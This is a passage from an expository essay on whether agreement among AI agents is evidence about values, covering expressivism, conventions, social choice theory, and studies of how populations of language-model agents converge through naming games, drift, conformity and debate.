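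The encyclopedia also reports an objection from the philosopher Christopher McMahon, who thinks Habermas's principle is ambiguous. On one reading, each participant judges independently whether a norm would satisfy everyone's interests, and the judgments coincide. Each participant can then be right or wrong, and a jury theorem might apply. On the other reading, validity comes from a single judgment that all the participants make jointly, so nobody has a reason to form a view before the others do. If one person later breaks with the norm, the agreement is no longer unanimous, so the norm lapses and nobody can tell the dissenter that they are mistaken. McMahon believes that Habermas intends the joint reading and that it is incoherent.

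Habermas could answer that the dissenter is mistaken if they would accept the norm under better conditions. This is reasonable, but it relies on an ideal agreement that is independent of what the group actually agreed to. Anyone who says an agreed norm could be wrong needs such a standard.

The ideal agreement may also not determine a single norm. Perhaps everyone could accept an inheritance tax of 20%, 30% or 40%, but nothing outside that range. A group that chose 60% would then have made a mistake, but a group that chose 30% would not have discovered anything that a group choosing 40% had missed.

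### Value judgments as attitudes

*Expressivism* is the view that value judgments express attitudes instead of describing facts. Its best-known modern defenders are Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard. For Blackburn, someone who says eating meat is wrong expresses disapproval of it. For Gibbard, they express acceptance of norms that rule it out or, in his later work, a plan for how to live. Gibbard also suggests that people evolved the ability to discuss norms because it helped them coordinate.

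If 70 out of 100 people say that eating meat is wrong, an expressivist learns that 70 people disapprove of it. This is no more evidence of a further moral fact than the size of a football crowd is evidence of which team deserves support. The theorems still apply to the factual beliefs behind people's attitudes, such as how much pigs suffer on farms. Once people agree on these facts, any remaining difference is in attitude, and they can only live with it, persuade one another or compromise.

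Some critics of Condorcet-style arguments for democracy reach a similar conclusion about politics. The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg wrote in 2015 that most of the questions democracies face are not plausibly true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Russell Muirhead's 2014 criticism of Hélène Landemore, who defends democracy on the basis of the quality of its decisions, as an example of the same doubt. The encyclopedia itself says that some decisions, perhaps those about matters of taste, may have no correct answer, and that the status of moral judgments is controversial.

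People who give up meat on moral grounds often say that they used to be wrong, but expressivism seems to leave no room for moral mistakes. Blackburn tries to explain this way of talking without moral facts, in a view he calls *quasi-realism*. On his account, saying it is true that cruelty is wrong is just saying that cruelty is wrong, which expresses disapproval. Saying that cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it expresses disapproval of cruelty in that situation too. And if you admit that you may be wrong about meat, you are admitting that you might change your mind if you became better informed, more consistent or more sympathetic.

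A quasi-realist can let θ stand for whether eating meat is wrong and insist that nothing a group concludes can change it. This seems to provide a process-independent standard, but the theorems also require voters to be more likely to call meat-eating wrong if it is wrong than if it is not, and an expressivist has to explain what that means. Gibbard's answer is roughly that regarding someone as a reliable judge of how to live means planning to rely on their judgment. Two observers with different plans can then assign different levels of competence to the same voters, even if they agree about everything the voters think and do.

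Suppose Priya and Tom read the answers that 101 people have given to ten moral questions. A typical respondent agrees with Priya on eight of them and with Tom on three, so Priya estimates the respondents' competence at 0.8 and Tom estimates it at 0.3. If the respondents vote independently on a new question, Priya can conclude from Condorcet's theorem that the majority is almost certainly right, while Tom can conclude that it is almost certainly wrong. Both used their own values to estimate competence, so applying the theorem only made them more confident in those values.

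Realists would also find it hard to estimate the voters' competence, but they think there is a fact about it that Priya or Tom could get wrong. Quasi-realists can use the same words, but by their own account, saying that Tom underestimates the voters expresses a further attitude towards them. So quasi-realism lets people state the theorems' assumptions about values, but it does not show that judgments depend on moral facts in a way that could make a count of votes informative to someone who did not already trust the voters.

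Returning to idealised values could give a more substantial world state, namely what a person would approve of after every improvement they would welcome. This goes beyond Blackburn's view, because he does not claim that "wrong" means "what I would disapprove of after improvement". And if Priya and Tom would end up with different attitudes after those improvements, there would be two world states instead of one.

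The philosopher Andy Egan raised a related problem in 2007. If being wrong means having an attitude that improvement would change, then someone whose attitude would survive every improvement cannot think that attitude might be wrong, but can think this of someone else's equally stable attitude. A group of AI agents could be in this position if its shared values had survived all the reflection that the agents themselves regarded as an improvement, and so could a rival group with the opposite values.

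### How AI agents settle on a name

Some agreements are correct because people share them. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis gave the example of a dropped phone call. Both people want exactly one of them to ring back, and it does not matter which. If both expect the original caller to do it, the original caller should. Lewis defined a convention as a regularity that people follow because they expect others to, when a different one would also have worked.

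In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether groups of language models form conventions without anyone directing them. They used the *naming game*, in which pairs of agents try to choose the same name. A typical group had 24 agents, all running on the same model, and the names were ten letters of the alphabet. In each interaction, two randomly selected agents each chose a letter. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent saw a record of its last five interactions. The instructions did not mention a wider group, and nothing rewarded the agents for group-wide consensus.

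The researchers used four models from 2023 and 2024: three versions of Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Several letters were about equally popular at first, and then one rapidly took over until every agent used it. With three of the four models, the agents reached consensus within about 15 rounds of 24 interactions each. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached consensus, as did groups choosing among all 26 letters.

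Some letters were more likely to win than others. When the whole alphabet was available, groups always settled on A, because individual agents overwhelmingly chose it from the start. These agents had a *built-in lean*, a tendency acquired in training to favour one option before hearing from any other agent. When the only options were Q and M, agents from all four models initially chose each about equally often, but their groups settled on one letter more often than the other. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a *collective bias*.

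In one of the Llama models, agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction and 48.7% in their second, neither of which differs significantly from half. By the third interaction the figure was 56.3%. The increase came from how agents responded to their history. An agent that had chosen M and met Q, then chosen Q and met M, went back to M 85% of the time. An agent with the reverse history went back to Q only 45% of the time. As M became more common, agents met it more often in successful interactions, which made them still more likely to use it.

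So each agent treated the two letters differently, but only after certain experiences, and a test of agents with no history could not reveal this. Someone who found every agent neutral in isolation would have wrongly predicted that the two letters were equally likely to win.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may have recognised a well-known type of game from their training data. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered that every model they questioned identified the game as one against a single opponent. If agents had kept the first letter that worked, the strategy the models gave when asked, different pairs would have stuck to different letters and the group would never have agreed. The reply makes a good case that the interaction mattered. But both explanations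 have the same implication for the theorems, because neither Q nor M was the correct name before the group settled on it.

Later simulations used pairs of socially loaded words. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded how likely four models were to choose each word after every possible history, and used these probabilities to simulate groups of many sizes. When the words were "her" and "his", groups of Qwen or Phi agents tended to settle on "her" and groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents on "his", although the individual agents started with nearly identical tendencies. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". These results show that a group's consensus can be the opposite of what its members initially favoured. They do not reveal the models' attitudes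 towards women or gay people, because the words were only labels in a game.

Who talks to whom can also affect which word wins. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, ran the same game on different networks. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached consensus, the same word usually won on every network. But with GPT-4o and the pair "she" and "he", "she" won every run among 100,000 agents who could all meet one another, while "he" won every run when each agent had four fixed partners. In other groups the winner may depend on chance, through drift, which *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) examines.

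### Whether any values are like names

In the naming game, a shared name is correct because of how the points work. If a share *s* of the other agents use M, an agent that chooses M can expect

$$100s-50(1-s)=150s-50$$

points, while one that chooses Q can expect $100-150s$. M is the better choice whenever *s* is above one half, and Q is better whenever it is below. If everyone uses M, M earns 100 points and Q loses 50. If everyone used Q, the figures would be reversed.

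The group's agreement is excellent evidence to a newcomer about which name to use, because the convention was in place before the newcomer arrived. But it is no evidence that the group should have adopted M instead of Q. Flint Ashery and colleagues also showed that a convention can be replaced. They added agents that always used the rival name, and once there were enough of them, everyone else switched to that name, which was then as correct as the old one had been. The share required ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and the name.

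A value is arbitrary in the way a name is if the opposite practice would have been just as good had everyone followed it. Some social rules are like this, such as the colour mourners wear, which is black in some countries and white in others. Either colour shows respect where people understand it that way. Respect for the dead is itself harder to treat as arbitrary, because people who value it do not usually think that mocking the dead would be just as good if everyone did it.

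Flint Ashery and colleagues list moral judgments alongside greetings and language as examples of conventions. In their reply to Barrie and Törnberg, they define a convention as the outcome everyone expects when there are two or more equivalent actions, though they note that other researchers relax the equivalence requirement. Slavery and its abolition are not equivalent for the people enslaved. The naming game gives both players the same score and affects nobody else, whereas a moral norm often benefits the people who follow it at the expense of others. A society in which everyone expected slavery would be well coordinated, but that coordination would show only that slavery was stable.

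Many values fall somewhere in between. David Hume argued that property depends on convention, since people respect one another's possessions because they expect the same in return. A society needs some rules about who owns what, and several sets of rules would work, but some favour landowners and others favour tenants. Suppose one rule gives landowners 3 units of benefit and tenants 1, another gives landowners 1 and tenants 3, and everyone gets nothing if the two groups follow different rules. Either rule is stable once people expect each other to follow it. Each group still has a reason to prefer the rule that favours it, and the fact that everyone follows a rule does not settle whether it is fair.

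### What would replace the jury theorems

People who think questions about values have no independent answer still need ways to make joint decisions. They can use theories that treat people's preferences as claims to be weighed instead of as evidence of a correct answer.

*Social choice theory* studies which voting rules meet which conditions. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for two options, majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and always lets one voter's change of mind break a tie. This supports majority voting without assuming that the majority is likely to be right about anything. With three or more options there is no such tidy result. Suppose three agents rank honesty, kindness and autonomy in these orders:

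| Agent | Most important | Next | Least important |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honesty | Kindness | Autonomy |
| 2 | Kindness | Autonomy | Honesty |
| 3 | Autonomy | Honesty | Kindness |

Two of the three voters put honesty above kindness, two put kindness above autonomy, and two put autonomy above honesty, so the majority has no consistent ranking. Condorcet discovered these cycles himself. The economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of modest conditions, including respecting unanimous preferences and not letting one voter dictate the result. If there were a correct ranking, a cycle would be a sign that some voters were mistaken. If there is none, the group has to choose a rule for breaking cycles, and different rules favour different voters.

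*Bargaining theory* takes account of what each party would get without an agreement. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that the parties should choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains. If two towns are dividing 100 units of water, and without a deal the first would get 20 and the second nothing, Nash's solution gives the first 60 and the second 40. The first town gets more because it has less to lose if talks fail. Habermas would not regard this as settling a moral question, since he distinguishes agreement based on reasons everyone can share from a contract that suits each party's own interests.

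A group can also use a procedure that people accept as fair, such as drawing lots, taking turns or giving each person one vote. Someone still has to decide what makes a procedure fair and who is entitled to take part. Rawls and Habermas each try to answer these questions before the group makes any particular decision, and an expressivist would regard their answers as expressing attitudes too.

If a company runs a million copies of an AI model, applying a jury theorem requires knowing how much evidence each additional copy provides, whereas designing a fair procedure requires deciding whether copies are entitled to vote at all. If every copy were entitled to a vote, the company could win any vote by running more of them. Copies could still have the authority to set a hospital's priorities if patients and staff had agreed to delegate that decision to them. Their decision would then have the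 same authority whether they were unanimous or narrowly divided.

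## What happens to a group's values when no outside signal arrives

If questions about values have no independent answers, agents cannot receive evidence about what the answers are. Even if such answers exist, a group of AI agents that talk only to one another may receive no new evidence about them. Either way, the outcome depends on what the agents brought to the conversation and how they respond to one another.

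### Pooling beliefs without evidence

Suppose that every private signal in non-Bayesian social learning is uninformative, meaning that it has the same probability *c* under every hypothesis. The Bayesian step then becomes

$$\psi_k(\theta)=\frac{c\,\mu_k(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}c\,\mu_k(\theta')}=\mu_k(\theta),$$

so it leaves the agent's belief exactly as it was, and only the averaging with neighbours remains.

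To see where the averaging leads, take two hypotheses, A and B, and let $\lambda_k$ be the logarithm of agent *k*'s odds for A against B. A weighted geometric average of beliefs is an ordinary weighted average of their logarithms, and the rescaling cancels out when one belief is divided by the other. In each round, therefore,

$$\lambda_k(t+1)=\sum_\ell w_{k\ell}\,\lambda_\ell(t).$$

This is DeGroot averaging applied to log-odds, so in a connected network without cycling, every agent ends up with the average of the starting log-odds, weighted by influence.

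Suppose three agents with equal influence consider whether a hospital should put honesty before comfort when it gives patients bad news. They start with "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, which are odds of 9, 1.5 and 0.25. The cube root of the product of these odds is 1.5, so the agents settle at a probability of 0.6. If the first agent had half the influence and the others a quarter each, they would settle at 0.70. If the third agent had half, they would settle at 0.49 and lean slightly towards "no". The final belief depends only on the agents' starting beliefs and how much influence each has.

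The agents' starting beliefs may contain information, perhaps from training, and the average keeps some of it, but the conversation adds none. Averaging also cannot make the group more confident than its most confident member, because an average always lies between the highest and lowest values. When informative signals arrive, however, the log-odds grow without limit. If a group becomes nearly certain without new evidence, something other than averaging must have caused it.

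### Copying single choices

Agents often tell one another which option they choose but not how confident they are. In the simplest model of this, each of *N* agents holds one of two options, neither of which has any advantage. At each step, a randomly chosen agent tells another randomly chosen agent its option, and the listener adopts it.

If *k* agents hold option A, their number rises by one when the speaker holds A and the listener holds B. The probability of this is

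$$\frac{k}{N}\cdot\frac{N-k}{N-1}.$$

The number of agents holding A rises by one when the speaker holds A and the listener holds B, and falls by one when the speaker holds B and the listener holds A. These two cases are equally likely, so on average the number does not change.

Any particular group does change, however, and it eventually becomes unanimous. From every mixed state there is some chance of a run of copies that eliminates one option, and an eliminated option can never return. Let *q* be the probability that A wins. The final share of A is 1 with probability *q* and 0 otherwise, so its average is *q*. Since the average share never moved from its starting value,

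$$q=\frac{k}{N}.$$

When agents copy one another, the chance that they all end up with an option equals its starting share. If six out of ten agents start with A, copying leads to a unanimous B in 40% of cases, whereas a majority vote would always choose A. Either way, someone who meets the group afterwards sees all ten agents agree.

Copying also removes the advantage that large groups have in Condorcet's theorem. If 601 voters are each right 55% of the time and vote independently, the majority is almost always right. If they instead copy one another until they agree, the correct option wins with a probability equal to its average starting share, 55%, so the group is no more reliable than one of its members.

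### Luck in small groups, lean in large ones

In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Hidenori Tanaka of Harvard and NTT Research extends this model to agents that change their minds gradually. Each agent has a probability for every option. The speaker draws one option according to its probabilities, and the listener moves a fraction α of the way towards it. If α is 1, the listener copies the speaker. Tanaka calls the resulting movement *memetic drift*, by analogy with genetic drift, in which a gene becomes common by chance.

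If agents who each considered two options equally likely shared their probabilities, they would stay at 50–50 forever. When they share only a single choice, an agent at 50–50 must still name one option, and the listener treats that arbitrary choice as evidence. The listener then becomes slightly more likely to name the same option to someone else.

Tanaka measures the group's progress by averaging all the agents' probabilities for each option, squaring these averages and adding them up. With *K* options, the total is 1/*K* when the group is evenly divided and 1 when it is unanimous. From an even start, each interaction raises it by an average of

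$$\frac{\alpha^2}{mN^2}\left(1-\frac1K\right),$$

where *m* is the number of independent draws in each message. A group of 100 therefore drifts a hundred times more slowly per interaction than a group of 10. Longer messages slow the drift too, because several draws give the listener a better picture of the speaker's probabilities.

To test these predictions, Tanaka ran naming games with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Groups of 2 to 32 agents chose among three made-up labels, with no reward and no correct answer, and each agent remembered the last ten labels it had heard. With both models, the number of interactions needed for consensus grew roughly as the square of group size, and early drift shrank by roughly the same factor.

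A built-in lean changes the odds. Suppose the lean multiplies a speaker's odds of naming option A by $e^h$. From an even start, Tanaka's approximation for A's chance of winning is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Gamma}},\qquad \Gamma=\frac{mNh}{\alpha}.$$

If *h* is 0.02, an agent that is otherwise evenly divided names A about 50.5% of the time. Few tests of a single agent would detect that lean. With α at 0.5 and one draw per message, A wins about 58% of the time in a group of 8, 88% in a group of 50, and practically always in a group of 800. This happens because random variation in individual choices averages out in larger groups, while the lean pushes every agent the same way.

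GPT-4o agents had to choose between the labels "Dog" and "Cat". With 8 agents, the winner varied from run to run, but with 800, "Cat" won consistently. That consistency is good reason to think the larger group's result was not luck, but it does not show that the agents had discovered something about cats.

Drift requires only a choice among options that seem about equally good, so it can affect value judgments even though they are very different from labels for an object. *Memetic Drift in Multi-Agent LLMs* applies the same model to cases where several perspectives are defensible, including a prompt about a city's budget plans. A panel of eight agents that agreed on one of these plans might have agreed on another if a different agent had spoken first.

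### Conformity and lean

In Tanaka's basic model, an agent meets each option in proportion to how common it is. Agents that can see everyone's opinion at once may follow the majority more strongly than agents in this model do. An earlier study by Giordano De Marzo, Claudio Castellano and David Garcia found that language model agents can coordinate spontaneously in large groups, and that more advanced models follow the majority more closely.

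*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency on questions that include values. The researchers used nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, such as rehabilitative and punitive justice, or privacy and national security, along with a few harmless pairs such as cats and dogs. In groups of typically 50 agents, they repeatedly picked one agent, showed it a list of the opinions the others supported, and asked which one it wanted to support. The agents gave no reasons and did not remember earlier rounds or their own previous opinions.

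Let *m* be the share of agents that support opinion A minus the share that support B, so that it runs from −1 to 1. For almost all models and pairs, the probability that an agent chose A closely followed the law

$$P(m)=\tfrac12\bigl[\tanh\beta(m+h)+1\bigr].$$

Here β measures *conformity*, or how strongly the agent responds to the majority. If β is zero, the agent chooses at random. The agent's lean is *h*, which is positive if it favours A and negative if it favours B. Equivalently, the agent's log-odds for A are $2\beta(m+h)$, so the effects of the majority and the lean add.

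Suppose β is 2 and *h* is 0.1. The law then gives these probabilities:

| Share of agents supporting A | Probability that the next agent chooses A |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6% |
| 30% | 23% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 70% | 88% |
| 90% | 97% |

If the group starts evenly split, the agents' lean towards A makes A's support grow to about 99%. But if A starts with 30%, the next agent chooses it only 23% of the time, so its support shrinks. A large group that starts with less than about 40% supporting A ends up with roughly 96% supporting B, even though every agent leans towards A.

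The group comes to rest where agents choose A exactly as often as A is already represented, which means that

$$m=\tanh\beta(m+h).$$

If β is 1 or less, this equation has only one solution, on the side of the lean. If β is above 1, there is also a stable solution on the other side, as long as the lean is weaker than

$$h_c=\sqrt{1-\tfrac1\beta}-\tfrac1\beta\,\operatorname{artanh}\sqrt{1-\tfrac1\beta}.$$

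For β = 2 the threshold is about 0.27, so a lean of 0.1 towards A is too weak to move a group that starts well on the other side. With a lean of 0.3, the group would move to A from any start. Below the threshold, chance could eventually move a finite group to A, but in a large group this can take an extremely long time.

Groups of Google's Gemma 3 27B showed both patterns. When asked whether to classify people by gender self-identification or biological sex, groups that started evenly divided always moved to self-identification. When 90% started with biological sex, nearly every group stayed there. When 70% did, some groups ended at biological sex and others at self-identification. Between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the groups chose renewable energy whatever the starting split. The share of opinion pairs below the threshold was more than 60% for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5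 Flash and 30% for GPT-5 mini.

The researchers also checked the threshold directly. For each model, they took 20 random pairs and started groups with 95% of the agents on the side the model did not favour. The threshold correctly separated the pairs where groups stayed on that side from those where they returned to the favoured one. Rewording the prompt preserved the shape of the law but shifted β and *h*, which could move a pair across the threshold.

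In groups of 20 to 500, conformity stayed about the same or increased with size, while the lean tended to weaken. This is compatible with Tanaka's finding that large groups amplify a weak lean, because the starting points differ. Both models predict that a large group will follow its lean if it starts evenly split. But if a clear majority starts out against the lean, strong conformity can keep the group there.

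De Marzo and colleagues call a group *misaligned* if it settles against its lean. The label makes sense if the developer has trained the right values into each agent, but the experiment measures only what the agents favour. If the lean is a prejudice, a group that settles on the other side has improved. The models also tended to lean the same way, especially within one model family, so different models may favour the same side without that side being right.

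Discussion in small groups follows a similar pattern. In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Okawa (2026) had agents debate questions with no correct answer, in which they chose between two symbols or assigned sets of tasks to a woman's or a man's name. At a low *temperature*, the setting that controls how random the models' answers are, even weak leanings grew into near-unanimity within a few rounds. Higher temperatures weakened this effect. De Marzo and colleagues found that temperature made little difference, but they only tried settings up to 0.5, while Okawa went up to 1.5.

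In groups of only a few agents, chance blurs the threshold between division and consensus, so the shift from one to the other is gradual as conformity rises. Okawa also found that mixing models narrowed the range of outcomes. On a scale from −1 to 1, groups of three identical agents ended between −0.7 and 0.5, depending on the lean the experiment imposed, while groups of three different models ended between −0.5 and 0.2. Mixing models also weakened agreement, but that is reasonable when there is no correct answer for the agents to find.

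### Groups with and without private evidence

Two studies from Ali Sayed's laboratory at EPFL, a university in Lausanne, show how differently groups can behave when they have evidence. Firsova and colleagues asked agents to identify a film from three options, which every agent initially considered equally likely. In each of 15 rounds, each agent received a private clue, such as a tag describing the film's theme or style, updated its probabilities, and then revised them after seeing its neighbours' probabilities.

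A network of 12 agents had to choose among *Pulp Fiction*, *Forrest Gump* and *Jurassic Park*. A second network of 23 agents had *Fight Club* as an option instead of *Jurassic Park* and received harder clues, some from the wrong film. In both networks, the agents' beliefs concentrated on the correct film, *Pulp Fiction*, and closely followed the path that non-Bayesian social learning predicted.

The correct film was *Pulp Fiction* both times, so a lean towards it in the language model could have helped the agents. The researchers used the same model to estimate how informative each clue was, so the predicted path might contain the same lean. Repeating the experiment with clues about *Forrest Gump* would show whether the lean mattered. Still, the theorem gives good reason to expect the agents to succeed, because they started out undecided and received clues that distinguished the films.

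The other study, *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026), gave the agents no private evidence. Twenty agents discussed one of eight debatable topics, including euthanasia, veganism, gene editing and bitcoin. The researchers told each agent whether to start out for, neutral or against, and how much weight to give its own opinion. The agents then exchanged short written statements for 80 rounds, and a separate model scored each statement from 0 (against) to 1 (for).

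The agents usually came to agree. Across 315 runs, the standard deviation of their final scores averaged only 0.083. DeGroot averaging predicted how fast they would agree. The theory calculates this speed from a number between 0 and 1, written $|\lambda_2|$, that depends on the network's weights. Disagreement should halve every

$$\frac{\ln 2}{-\ln|\lambda_2|}$$

rounds, or about every 6.6 rounds if $|\lambda_2|$ is 0.9, and the measured times closely matched this formula.

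But averaging did not predict where the agents would agree. Its forecasts of the final scores had a root-mean-square error of 0.32 on a scale 1 unit long. When the researchers sorted the outcomes into for, neutral and against, the forecasts were right 32% of the time, about as often as random guesses.

To find out what determined the outcome, Yazici and colleagues ran 150 further experiments in which most agents started on the same side. On bitcoin, groups that started against it tended to stay against it, while groups that started in favour could still turn against it. On veganism, the tendency was towards support. The researchers concluded that the model's leaning on each topic affected the outcome more than the agents' starting opinions did. But they tested only these two topics in this way, and they inferred the leanings from how the discussions ended.

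The two studies differ in much more than the presence of evidence:

| | Films | Debatable topics |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | gpt-oss-120b | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Group and length | 12 or 23 agents, 15 rounds | 20 agents, 80 rounds |
| Starting point | Equal belief in three films | A stance assigned by the researchers |
| Private evidence | A new clue every round | None |
| Messages | Probabilities | Written statements |
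| Measure of belief | The agents' own probabilities | Another model's score |

The comparison therefore does not prove that private evidence made the difference. For instance, the researchers assigned strong starting stances, telling some agents to act as people who hated bitcoin and others as people who loved it. An agent that later became more moderate may have dropped the role. Comparing the groups with agents that restated their views without talking to others would show how much of the change came from discussion.

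In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, Yang (2026) had agents exchange ratings of claims on a scale from 0 to 100, and started groups at different average ratings. On debatable questions such as remote work and nuclear power, the agents' own leanings had little effect, and groups of all four models tested ended close to their starting average. On the claim that the Earth is flat, the agents' leanings outweighed the starting average in groups of Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, which ended near zero wherever they started. Gemini 3.5 Flash agents just averaged their ratings on that claim too.

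When Yang replaced the numbers with written arguments, groups of six Claude or GPT-5.5 agents nearly agreed, while DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen agents remained far apart. DeepSeek agents had moved the most when shown a single neighbour's number but barely moved when shown a group's arguments. So a model's response to one other agent is a poor guide to what a group of them will do.

Yang calls a consensus an artifact if the model's prior opinion determines it. Such a consensus can still be correct, as it is on the flat-Earth claim. The models learned the Earth's shape from their training, and their prior opinion protects the group from a bad start. A prior opinion can therefore reflect good evidence, but someone has to show that training gave the model evidence about the question. This is easy to show for the Earth's shape, but whether training gives a model evidence about the value of liberty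 is the point in dispute.

### Bias that builds up with each exchange

Averaging cannot move a group outside the range of its starting opinions, but language models do not always average. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured how eight small open models, with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, revise their stated confidence in a claim. Each test conversation showed the model as having already stated its confidence, such as 20%. The model then read another participant's estimate, such as 80%, and gave a new estimate of its own. Dhayalkar calculated this new estimate from the probabilities the model assigned to every possible answer.

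If two agents at 20% and 80% move towards each other by equal amounts, their average stays at 50%. Dhayalkar found that the average often moved, and that agents sometimes moved away from the other participant's estimate. They did so in 5% to 24% of exchanges where the two estimates were at least 30 points apart, depending on the model.

Even a small shift can decide the outcome if it happens again and again. Suppose each round raises the group's average confidence by a constant amount *b*. After *T* rounds, the average is

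$$\min\{1,\;m(0)+Tb\},$$

where *m*(0) is now the group's starting average confidence. If *b* is 0.02, a group that starts at 0.7 reaches certainty after 15 rounds, and a group that starts at 0.3 reaches it after 35. The starting opinions affect only how long it takes.

Dhayalkar used 15 true claims (such as that octopuses have three hearts), 15 popular myths (such as that bats are blind) and 15 uncertain claims (such as that people will land on Mars before 2040). If the models had been weighing evidence, they should have moved up on the true claims and down on the myths. The table below shows the average shift in one exchange, where +0.10 means a rise of ten percentage points. The last column gives the verdict that simulated groups of 10,000 agents usually reached on myths.

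| Model | Shift on true claims | Shift on myths | Group's view of myths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | +0.229 | +0.248 | Believed |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +0.100 | +0.096 | Believed |
| Qwen2.5 3B | +0.003 | −0.070 | Rejected |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.069 | −0.025 | Believed |
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.102 | −0.015 | Believed |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.107 | −0.040 | Rejected |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.187 | −0.088 | Rejected |
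| Mistral 7B | +0.050 | −0.084 | Rejected |

The two smallest models raised their confidence by about the same amount whether a claim was true or false, so they were simply agreeing. Their simulated groups ended at the same average confidence whether they started at 0.3 or 0.7. Llama, Mistral and Gemma 2 distinguished true claims from myths, and so did their groups. Qwen2.5 3B groups also rejected the myths, but groups of 12 real agents ended below 50% on a true claim too, because this model tended to lower its confidence in general.

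Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B do not fit the simple formula. Their average shift on myths was slightly negative, yet 83% and 88% of their simulated groups came to believe the myths. Real groups of 12 agents also ended at average confidences of 0.73 and 0.79. One possible reason is that the group experiments used only two of the 15 myths. Another is that the shift depends on how confident the agents already are, so the average over all starting points can be negative even if the shift is positive at the confidence levels a group passes through.

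Dhayalkar gives no separate shift for the 15 uncertain claims, and none of the 45 claims concerned values, so these results do not show which way a group would move on a moral question. They do show that a model's tendency to agree or doubt can push a group towards certainty without evidence. A researcher can spot the error on a myth by looking up the answer, but could mistake the same confident agreement on a value question for moral insight.

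Wording also mattered. In simulated groups of Qwen2.5 3B agents, average confidence across the claims ended at 0.30 when agents stated their estimates assertively and 0.61 when they hedged, although the estimates, starting opinions and networks were the same in both cases. The network had much less effect. In real groups, changing it moved the final confidence in myths by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. This may not hold for every task, since in some naming games the network determined which word won.

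The simulated groups of 10,000 used a function that Dhayalkar fitted to the individual exchanges. In tests with 12 real agents over eight rounds, this function predicted the next step better than DeGroot averaging did for every model. All the models were far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, which may behave differently.

### Separating signal, lean and luck

When a group agrees on a value question, the cause may be evidence, a built-in bias, the majority it started with, or chance. Researchers could distinguish these in an experiment if they knew the correct answer and could change it. A question about what people in a town value would be suitable, such as whether most of them would rather have a library or a swimming pool.

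The researchers would interview people in two towns, one that prefers the library and one that prefers the pool. Each agent would receive private excerpts from different interviews in one of the towns, and the group would discuss what its residents prefer. Other groups would discuss the same question without excerpts. The researchers would then vary one thing at a time:

| What decides the outcome | Swap the towns' interviews | Reverse the starting majority | Repeat the same run |
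|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | The winner changes | Same winner | Same winner |
| Lean | Same winner | Same winner | Same winner |
| Starting majority | Same winner | The winner changes | Same winner |
| Luck | No consistent effect | The odds change | The winner varies |

In practice, several of these influences will usually operate together, and Yang's method can estimate how strongly the lean and the starting opinions each count when there is no evidence. Suppose agents rate the library from 0 to 100, and groups that start with averages of 20, 50 and 80 end at 56, 68 and 80. The final average rises by 0.4 points for every point at the start. In Yang's model,

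$$m_{\text{final}}=(1-\kappa)\,m_{\text{start}}+\kappa p,$$

where *p* is the rating the model is pulled towards and κ is the strength of the pull. These results give a κ of 0.6 and a *p* of 80. A straight line would not fit groups that follow a majority only once it is large enough, so the researchers would need many starting points, including some near an even split.

Some leans appear only after agents interact, as Ashery and colleagues found in the naming game, so asking single agents for their opinion would not be enough to measure the lean. The researchers should also ask isolated agents to reconsider their answers without hearing from anyone, as Dhayalkar did, to find out how much those answers change on their own. Swapping the order and names of the options would show whether the agents favoured the library itself or just the first option on the list.

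Ruling out luck takes many runs. If a weak shared lean gives one option a 58% chance of winning in groups of eight, researchers would need about 300 runs to have a good chance of telling this apart from an even contest. Running larger groups would also help, because random drift should weaken as groups grow, while a shared lean should decide the outcome more often.

Researchers should also repeat the experiments with several language models. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) points out that earlier studies had not compared rival mathematical models of opinion change across different language models under the same conditions. Without that comparison, it is hard to know whether a result comes from the language model or from the experiment's design.

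This experiment works because the correct answer is a fact about the residents, and the researchers can choose a town where that fact is different. If the answer is instead a moral fact that is the same everywhere, researchers can still vary the starting opinions and repeat the runs to distinguish a systematic tendency from chance. But they cannot change the moral fact to see whether the agents' judgments change with it.

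## How much agreement is worth among agents with shared training

AI agents that have never communicated can still make the same mistakes, because they may be copies of one model, and even models from different developers learn from overlapping text. So someone has to work out how much weight agreement among isolated agents deserves before it can count as evidence.

### The weight of a unanimous verdict

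Agreement on an answer should multiply the odds that the answer is correct by the probability of that agreement if the answer is correct, divided by its probability if the answer is wrong. An agent with a competence of 0.6 gives a particular answer with probability 0.6 if that answer is correct and 0.4 if it is wrong, so its verdict multiplies the odds by 1.5. Ten such independent agents who all agree multiply the odds by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, so someone who was undecided should become 98% confident.

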